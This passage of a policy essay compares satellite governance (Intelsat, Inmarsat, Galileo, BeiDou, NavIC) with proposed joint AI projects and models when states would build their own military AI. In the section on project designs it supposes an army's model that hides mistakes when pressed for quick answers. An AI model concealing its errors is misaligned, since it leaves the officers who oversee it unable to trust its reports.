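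The Gulf War allies even leased capacity on Soviet Gorizont satellites when American circuits were full, according to a report in Jane's Military Communications that Reuters summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Allies Forced to Use Soviet Satellite*. The Soviet Union had voted for the resolution authorizing the war, so it was unlikely to cut them off. A military can also encrypt its messages before sending them, so that the satellite's owner cannot easily read them.

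The shared systems worked partly because Iraq did not interfere with them and coalition forces had almost six months to set up their network before the fighting began. Bedrosian and colleagues found no attempt to jam either the military or the commercial satellites, and expected determined jamming to degrade commercial service badly. A source quoted by IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation* also describes Inmarsat as lacking the "survivability" and protection against jamming that tactical users need. The Pentagon therefore had a strong technical reason to keep its own satellites, in addition to any worry about who governed the shared ones.

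### Galileo and its encrypted service

Galileo is the closest precedent for a civilian project that also serves armed forces. The EU owns it, the European Commission has overall responsibility, and the EU's 2021 space regulation defines it as a civil system under civil control. Anyone can use its open signals. A separate encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), is only for users that governments authorize, such as police forces, coast guards and militaries. The EU began offering initial services, including the PRS, in December 2016.

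Under a 2011 EU law, Decision 1104/2011, each member state has "unlimited and uninterrupted access" to Galileo's encrypted service worldwide. Each state also decides whether to use it and which of its own agencies may have receivers. A country does not need the other members' approval for the missions in which its army uses Galileo. If the system threatens the EU's security or is under threat, the member governments can order changes, normally by unanimous agreement. In an emergency, the EU's foreign policy chief can give provisional orders.

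These rules would suit a defense ministry better than most of the proposed AI projects would, because access is a legal right that does not depend on a vote, and the treaty partners do not judge individual uses. It is less clear whether the other members would respect that right if one member fought a war they strongly opposed, because that has not happened since the service opened. European forces also still depend heavily on GPS, the American navigation system, so they have not had to rely on Galileo alone.

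The United States, an ally, raised the first serious military objection to Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to warn his NATO counterparts about the system's planned signals. The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam civilian navigation signals in a war zone while its own troops kept using the encrypted military GPS signal. If Galileo's encrypted signal used the same frequencies as the military GPS signal, the Pentagon could not jam Galileo's signal without disrupting its own.

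The United States and the European Union settled their dispute over Galileo in June 2004 by agreeing on compatible signals. Europe kept its independent system but changed its signal plans to accommodate the Pentagon. The United States might likewise object to a joint AI project that gave other countries a capability it could not deny them, even if all the members were its allies.

### China, India and Britain without assured access

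Anyone could use GPS, but until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It gave allies such as Britain access to the encrypted military signal, but not China or India.

In October 2003 China signed an agreement to join Galileo and pledged about €200 million. Europe did not give it access to the encrypted service, and Chinese companies won less of the work than Beijing had hoped, especially after the EU took over all the funding. Meanwhile, China expanded its own system, BeiDou. It planned BeiDou signals on frequencies that Europe wanted for Galileo's encrypted service, much as Europe had once planned Galileo signals on frequencies that the Americans wanted.

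According to the Chinese government's 2016 white paper, China started BeiDou in 1994 and had two satellites working in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo. Its later disappointment with Galileo therefore doesn't explain why it started the program. A better-known explanation is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when the Chinese military is said to have lost track of test missiles because the GPS signal failed, but that was also two years after China began. Both disappointments may have persuaded China to build a bigger system faster, but it already wanted one of its own. BeiDou offered regional service from December 2012 and global service from July 2020.

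India's satellite navigation system has a similar founding story. During the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, the United States reportedly refused India's request for GPS data. The story is hard to verify, and it is unclear what the United States would have withheld, since anyone could receive the open signal. India discussed joining Galileo in 2005, but the next year its government approved a regional system. India launched the first satellite in July 2013 and the seventh in April 2016. The system, now called NavIC, covers India and about 1,500 kilometers around it, with an open service and a restricted one that the military can use.

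NavIC also shows that a national substitute can be vulnerable to failures in foreign parts. India bought the three atomic clocks on the first satellite from a Swiss company, and all three had failed by early 2017. Without them the satellite could not provide accurate positions. The launch of its replacement failed that August, and India did not fly a navigation satellite with an Indian-made clock until 2023.

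Britain had helped pay for Galileo and build it, but Brexit made it an outsider under the 2011 rules, which it had accepted as an EU member. Non-EU countries need a special agreement to use the encrypted service, and even then they may not make the security modules inside the receivers. Britain wanted its companies to keep working on the secure parts of the system, and the EU refused. In August 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study a national system, and in November Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would not use Galileo for defense or critical infrastructure.

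A full British system would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion. The government closed the program in September 2020 and began looking for newer, less conventional options. British forces still had the encrypted American signal, so a British system would have protected them mainly against a break with Washington or a failure of GPS. Ministers evidently did not think that protection was worth billions of pounds.

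China and India built their own navigation systems and Britain gave up on building one, probably because a trusted ally already offered Britain a military-grade service. Three cases cannot establish this firmly, because China and India also had larger ambitions in space and large state agencies to carry them out. Galileo is a further complication, because several of its members could use the encrypted American signal and still paid for an alternative. However, they paid for it jointly, and none of them also built a national navigation system.

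### The pattern and its limits

Militaries have relied on internationally governed suppliers for routine work and extra capacity, but kept national systems for anything they could not do without. The Pentagon, for example, leased civilian circuits for traffic between continents and used its own satellites to protect its battlefield links.

But this pattern is mostly American. Few other countries could afford two systems, and most of the coalition's members in the Gulf had no military satellites at all, so they relied on allies for both critical and routine work. The two were also hard to separate, since a headquarters in Saudi Arabia could have managed for a day without its link to Florida, but probably not for a month.

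Neither Intelsat nor Inmarsat seems to have cut off a major member's forces during a war. But the United States was Intelsat's dominant customer, and the UN had approved the Gulf War, so it is unknown how the members would have behaved if most of them had opposed a war.

### How an AI model differs from a satellite

The first difference favors a joint AI supplier. Intelsat could not give each member a copy of its satellites, so customers depended on the organization for as long as they used the service. A military with its own copy of a joint model could keep using it after a dispute, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

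Having a copy of the model also matters more for secrecy than it would have with satellites. Intelsat could relay an encrypted message without decrypting it, and a navigation receiver only receives signals, so it doesn't reveal its location to the satellite operator. A language model has to process the text of a request to answer it, so whoever hosts the model can normally see what the military asks.

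But if a military had its own copy of the model, the other members would have to trust it to keep to any peaceful-purposes clause. The partners in the International Space Station could not agree in 1988 on what "peaceful purposes" meant. According to Gantt, they resolved this by letting each partner decide, under its own law, whether the use of the modules it provided is peaceful. Members of an AI project could adopt the same rule for their own copies. The station's modules belong to separate partners, though, while every copy of a joint model would contain all the members' work, so a country that objected to an attack might find that its own engineers had helped to train the system used in it.

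A supplier can also train its rules into a model. Inmarsat's satellites would relay an order to fire just as they would a weather report, whatever the convention said, so nobody had to alter a satellite when the lawyers changed their interpretation on armed forces. If a joint project had trained its model to refuse help with combat, a new reading of the treaty would not make the model comply. Engineers would have to retrain it, and the members might disagree about whether they should.

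Hidden faults are also harder to find in an AI model than in a satellite navigation system. A ship's crew can compare its Galileo position with GPS or a chart, and many receivers combine several systems automatically. It is much harder to notice that a model has left something out of an intelligence summary, even with a second model to check it.

Development time may matter even more. BeiDou took about 26 years to reach global service, and NavIC took a decade to launch its first seven satellites. Both were still useful by then because a navigation signal does not go out of date quickly. A country that spent ten years building a frontier model would finish with one that its rivals had long surpassed. A national AI substitute therefore needs constant spending on new models, which makes it much less attractive to a country like Britain that balked at paying for satellites.

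International organizations are also slow. Auckenthaler reports that one change to Inmarsat's convention took four years to ratify and that another was still unratified after six. In 1994, Inmarsat put its planned satellite phone system in a separate company, partly because members feared that its council could not react quickly enough to competitors. That company went bankrupt in 1999, so leaving the treaty structure did not guarantee success. A joint AI project would need to let its managers release and update models without a new treaty each time, so members would give up some of the control that had reassured them.

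The Pentagon designed its own satellites for war, so they were better than Intelsat's at the work it cared about most. It used Intelsat as a supplement and lost little by keeping critical traffic on its own satellites. But if a joint AI project succeeded, its model would probably be better than most members' national models at nearly everything, including critical tasks. A military that followed the Pentagon's approach would then have to use its weaker model for the tasks where mistakes do the most harm.

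## Which states would build their own military AI, and how much racing that leaves

Relying on a weaker national model has drawbacks, but so does depending on a supplier that might withdraw or refuse. States would weigh these drawbacks differently. A simple rule helps explain why, but it is only an illustration, and all the numbers in the worked example are invented.

### A rule for building or buying

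A state builds a national substitute when:

(chance of being cut off × loss if cut off) + cost of use limits > cost of building + value lost by having a weaker model

The left side is the cost to a state of depending on an outside supplier, and the right side is the cost of having its own model. In the example, each term covers the next five years, and every term except the chance is in billions of dollars.

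The chance of being cut off is the probability that the supplier, or a government with power over it, ends the state's access in that time. The loss is the resulting harm, such as operations that go wrong before the armed forces find a replacement. Use limits prevent a state from using the model for lawful work that the supplier forbids or the model refuses to do. They can also include political conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

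The cost of building is what the state spends on chips, power, staff and repeated training, beyond what its companies would have spent anyway. The last term is what the armed forces lose by using a model worse than the supplier's.

| Invented numbers, in billions of dollars over five years | Leading power | Middle power | Small ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being cut off | 10% | 10% | 10% |
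| Loss if cut off | 3,000 | 600 | 40 |
| Cost of use limits | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost of depending on the supplier | 400 | 70 | 5 |
| Cost of building | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Value lost by having a weaker model | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Total cost of its own model | 220 | 150 | 50 |
| Decision | Builds | Buys | Buys |

The leading power builds its own model because that would cost it only 220, while depending on the supplier would cost it 400. It would lose the most if the supplier cut it off, since it plans to fight with the best AI available. Building is also cheap for its size, because its companies already train frontier models for commercial customers and the government pays only for the extra work.

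A government with several frontier companies at home, such as the United States, can have a national substitute without training any models itself. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the US national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

The middle power might be a European country with a capable army and no leading AI company. It buys, because building its own model would cost 150 and avoid a loss of only 70. It would start to build if it put the chance of a cut-off above about 23 percent. The small ally would not build even if it were certain of being cut off, because its own model would cost 50 and avoid a loss of only 41.

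### A copy of the weights or an open-weight model

A copy of the supplier's weights on the military's own computers reduces the loss from a cut-off and the cost of use limits. Suppose a copy reduces the middle power's cut-off loss from 600 to 250 and its cost of use limits from 10 to 5. Dependence then costs the middle power 30 instead of 70, and the small ally 2 instead of 5.

The leading power gains proportionally less, because an aging copy of a model is of limited use against a rival that keeps improving its own. If the leading power's loss falls to 2,000 and the cost of use limits falls to 50, dependence still costs 250, slightly more than building its own military AI.

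A good open-weight model helps in a different way, because a state can adapt it instead of training its own from scratch. The middle power might spend 5 on adapting and running one, and lose 40 because the open model is weaker than the supplier's. The small ally might spend 1 and lose 3. The leading power would spend 10 but lose 300, because its rival would gain a lead of several months.

| Total cost, in billions of dollars over five years | Leading power | Middle power | Small ally |
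|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the supplier without a copy | 400 | 70 | 5 |
| Depend on the supplier with a copy | 250 | 30 | 2 |
| Adapt an open-weight model | 310 | 45 | 4 |
| Train its own model | 220 | 150 | 50 |

The middle power and the small ally both do best by using the supplier's weights if they are given a copy, and by adapting an open-weight model if they aren't. The leading power does best by training its own model in either case, at least on these numbers. A joint project's rules on sharing weights would therefore matter most to middle powers, which could afford an alternative but would rather not pay for one.

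A military that adapts an open-weight model such as Llama gains a national substitute that it controls, but it does not advance frontier AI. Adapting a model adds much less to the race than a new training program does, so simply counting national substitutes would overstate the amount of racing.

The rule also treats each state as if it decided alone. When a rival gets a better model, a state loses more from being cut off by its supplier and also from using a weak model of its own. For a middle power, the first effect favors building and the second favors buying, so it may end up more dependent on the best supplier. A leading power could build a model nearly as good as the supplier's, so only the greater loss from a cut-off matters much to it, which favors building. Leading powers can therefore push each other to build even if no other state does.

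The chance of a cut-off is the hardest term to estimate. Allied customers have lost access to the newest American models once since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, for less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June 2026 directive might have been an aberration, but expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. They cite an executive order from the same month that created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and reports that other leading developers have let the US government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A cautious ministry could reasonably put the chance well above 10 percent.

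### The price of keeping up

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years and would pass $1 billion for the largest models by 2027. Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, now puts the growth rate at 3.5 times a year (*Trends in AI*, updated November 2026). At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in three years.

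Published cost estimates for individual training runs have risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Three years of growth at 3.5 times a year would have multiplied the cost by more than 40. Either growth has slowed or companies no longer reveal enough for outsiders to estimate the cost of their largest runs.

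The final training run is a small part of what a state would have to pay for. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and that a one-gigawatt data center costs almost $40 billion. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model. A gigawatt data center also takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the leading models will have improved by then.

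Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Even if it stopped growing, the $100 billion that the middle power spends over five years in the example would cover only about two and a half years of it. That would pay for a serious program but not one at the frontier, so the example also counts a loss of 50 for the middle power's weaker model.

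Staying a year or more behind the leaders is much cheaper than keeping pace with them. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model", though such a model may not be enough for cyber defense.

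### Two countries with most of the computing power

Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 percent. An Epoch AI count of large computing clusters in May 2025 supports that figure, with about three quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based largely on customs records, is slightly lower, with 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

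The American share is still rising. It reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

On either estimate, countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Even if a joint project persuaded all of them to stop training their own models, most of the race would remain. The United States and China would be the most important competitors, and the rule suggests that both would build their own military AI.

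China has much less computing power than the United States, but that is unlikely to stop it from building its own military AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Yet Chinese companies have the strongest open-weight models in the world. The chance that an American-led supplier would cut off the Chinese military is close to 100 percent, so the military would build its own AI even if that were far more expensive.

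The gap is also large for wealthy middle powers. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI program, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. But Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year, which amounts to twentyfold growth in less than two years.

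### How far open-weight models trail

On general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Western military that refuses to run Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

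The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cyber work than in general scores, and cyber work matters more to armed forces. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cyber gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing center, considered GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor.

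These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers had prepared for the public tests. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government with early access to such models would have a longer lead over an army using open weights than the public rankings suggest.

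Even so, for most states, a six-month lag is a smaller burden than building a frontier model would be. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state needs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for hardware to run them, and less than $10 million to adapt each one. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, which is a lot for a small army but well within a defense ministry's budget.

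Open weights are a less secure fallback for a state that has not already downloaded them. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could have put both of an ally's options under American influence. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights on their own machines and to have enough computing power to run them.

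National programs broadly follow the pattern in the example, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), which counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. But about 40 percent of all model projects train from scratch, partly because governments worry about being cut off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, found a similar split in an earlier edition. Of 40 projects that described their approach, 17 started from scratch, 19 used open weights and 4 did both.

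The projects that start from scratch do little to contradict the rule, because most of them are small. About two thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. A small model costs little to train, and for some tasks a country loses little by using one. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated better than one of Meta's Llama models. Such projects give governments some control, but none of them is close to the frontier.

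### Four designs for a joint project

The rule applies to four ways a joint project could handle military use. These differ in which states would still want their own frontier model and in how much members could learn from one another about making AI safe.

A civilian-only project would supply no armed forces. Defense ministries would be in the same position as if a supplier had already cut them off, so they would act much as they do now. The United States and China would continue their military programs, France would keep using Mistral, and Britain and Germany would keep buying American products.

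The armed forces could read any safety research a civilian project published, but they would share little of their own. If an army found that its model hid mistakes when an officer pressed it for a quick answer, the army would probably classify the finding, and civilian engineers might not discover the same fault until much later. But a rival might be more willing to join a project with no military customers.

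If the project gave copies of its model to all members' militaries, most middle powers and small allies would have little reason to build their own. If each military could run its copy but not retrain it, the leading power would still lean toward building its own model, since it would otherwise have to accept whatever limits the project had trained in.

All the armies would run the same model, so a fault that one found would affect all the others. Members would have a good reason to share their findings, but also a reason to keep them secret, because a country that reports a weakness in its own military AI tells every other member how to exploit it. They would probably share general faults, such as false confidence, but not those an enemy could trigger on purpose.

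The copies would also need protection. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level would probably stop criminal groups and insiders. If thieves took one copy, a country outside the project could catch up for free, and the members might respond by training a better model.

An allied project with a defense branch would suit the United States best, especially if the United States kept a majority of the votes. Allies that accepted American leadership would have less reason to build their own military AI. China would have more reason to do so, because its rivals would be developing military AI in a project it could not join. Countries such as India that want to stay out of alliances might also invest more in their own models.

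The branch's findings would mostly stay with its cleared staff and the countries that paid for it. The allies could still share a lot, including ways to test models on secret material. But the United States and China would learn almost nothing from each other about military AI accidents, and an accident in either country could endanger both.

With a shared base model, the members would train one frontier model together, and each would privately retrain its own copy. This would probably leave the fewest states training from scratch, because each military could remove limits it disliked. In the example, the right to retrain might cut the leading power's cost of use limits from 50 to 10. Relying on its copy would then cost it 210, slightly less than the 220 for building its own model. The numbers are invented and the margin is small, so the example proves nothing about a real country, but it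 indicates that control over retraining could matter more to a leading power than its share of the votes.

This design would leave the most safety work unshared. AISI explains that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Even if the project tested the base model thoroughly, no army would be using that version. Members could agree to run a common set of tests on their adapted models and report only whether they passed, but they would have to trust each other to run them honestly.

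| Design | Who would still build alone | Safety work that would go unshared |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use only | The leading powers; France with a domestic company; others buy or adapt | Nearly everything that militaries learn from their own models |
| Copies for all members' militaries | Probably the leading power; rivals outside | Faults that an enemy could exploit |
| Allied project with a defense branch | China and states that avoid alliances | Nearly all military findings, between the allies and China |
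| Shared base model adapted nationally | Rivals outside; perhaps no member | Tests and failures of each nationally adapted model |

Fewer militaries would build their own AI if the project gave them more control, but its members would then find it harder to know how safe the deployed models are. The best compromise may be to give members copies of the models that they can retrain only after the project has tested the changes. Many militaries might accept that for translation or logistics, though probably not for weapons.

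States that adapt open-weight models by themselves would miss out on shared safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk review of frontier models covers certain closed models but apparently not open-source ones. Each country would have to look for faults itself, and many would look for the same ones.

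### Whether military demand is too small to matter

The companies earn much more from other customers than from militaries, which is a good argument against the assumption so far that military demand is an important cause of the race. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon's award to OpenAI was worth at most $200 million, or about a day and a half of that revenue. All four Pentagon awards together were worth at most $800 million, which is less than a week of revenue at OpenAI's rate.

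The awards are even less important to the companies financially than they were when the Pentagon made them. In June 2025, $200 million was 2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, compared with 0.4 percent now. It would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026. The awards are not all that the Pentagon spends on these models, but the Pentagon would have to spend many times as much to become one of the companies' largest sources of income.

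This argument is right that commercial demand drives the companies. They would keep building larger models for programmers and offices even if every military stopped buying from them, so a joint project that gave militaries all they wanted would not end the commercial race.

But states have more powerful ways to affect the race than contracts. The United States justified its 2022 controls on chip exports largely by China's military use of AI. Those controls have since shaped China's whole AI industry, including civilian companies that sell nothing to the army. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the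 legal power it used against Anthropic a year later.

States also decide who gets computing power. CNAS counted 41 national AI projects in the first half of 2026, and 80 percent were for infrastructure such as data centers. The European Union wants to mobilize €200 billion for AI, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, and the United Arab Emirates has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt data center campus. The companies' defense revenue includes none of this money.

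Compelling a company can cost a government almost nothing. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he claimed the power to direct a company whose revenue far exceeded its Pentagon award. A government that believes its security depends on having the best AI could use the same law to keep a company building when its executives wanted to slow down. It could also refuse to sign an agreement that would slow everyone.

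This reply shows that states matter, but not that military demand explains everything they do. Many of the national data centers are for economic growth, and Washington's June 2026 order was about cyberattacks by anyone with access to the models, not about supplying its own forces. Some of these policies would continue even if every defense ministry had a supplier it trusted. Military demand probably matters most between the United States and China, because each government fears what the other's armed forces could do with a better model.

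### Drawing off chips and people

Even if a joint project satisfied no military, it might slow the race by taking chips and researchers away from competing programs. CNAS describes AI chip production as a binding constraint in 2026, so in the short run the chips the joint project buys would leave fewer for everyone else.

A joint project that bought AI chips might take them from users other than the frontier laboratories. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power does not go to the leading laboratories. A separate Epoch AI study found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and those companies also use chips for advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers. If the project bid up the price of chips, those uses might shrink first while OpenAI and Anthropic paid more. The project would reduce the leading laboratories'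 supply more in a few years if they used a much larger share of all chips by then, because they would have fewer other users to outbid.

The project would have to be very large to make a difference. Petropoulos and colleagues call for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for their European plan. At its recent rate, Anthropic would spend roughly that much on computing in one year, and it could be spending several times as much by the time the plan's data centers were ready.

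Governments could do more by controlling who may buy the chips. Belfield says that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. He would use access to chips to draw the remaining private projects into his partnership. If the United States and the allied countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment agreed to supply the joint project first, private AI companies might have to join it or wait for chips. Few of the plans explain why Washington would do this to its own companies.

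Moving chips to a joint project also doesn't slow AI development if the project trains frontier models just as quickly. The move helps only if the project is more careful than companies would be, for example by testing a model for six months when a company would have released it after one. A large lead would make that easier, but a joint project would take few of China's chips, which mostly come from its own factories, permitted imports or smugglers.

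Researchers may be easier to get than chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in 2025 alone. A project in Europe or Canada could hire some of the people who would once have gone to the United States. But it would struggle to match the frontier companies' pay, and hiring people who would not have joined an American laboratory anyway would not slow those laboratories down.

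Only the civilian design could offer recruits work with no military customers, which most of the leading American companies no longer offer. Some of the Google employees who objected to Project Maven in 2018 would presumably have valued that, as would Google DeepMind's Alex Turner in 2026. The civilian design may therefore be the best able to recruit people away from companies that supply armed forces, even though it would do the least to satisfy those forces.
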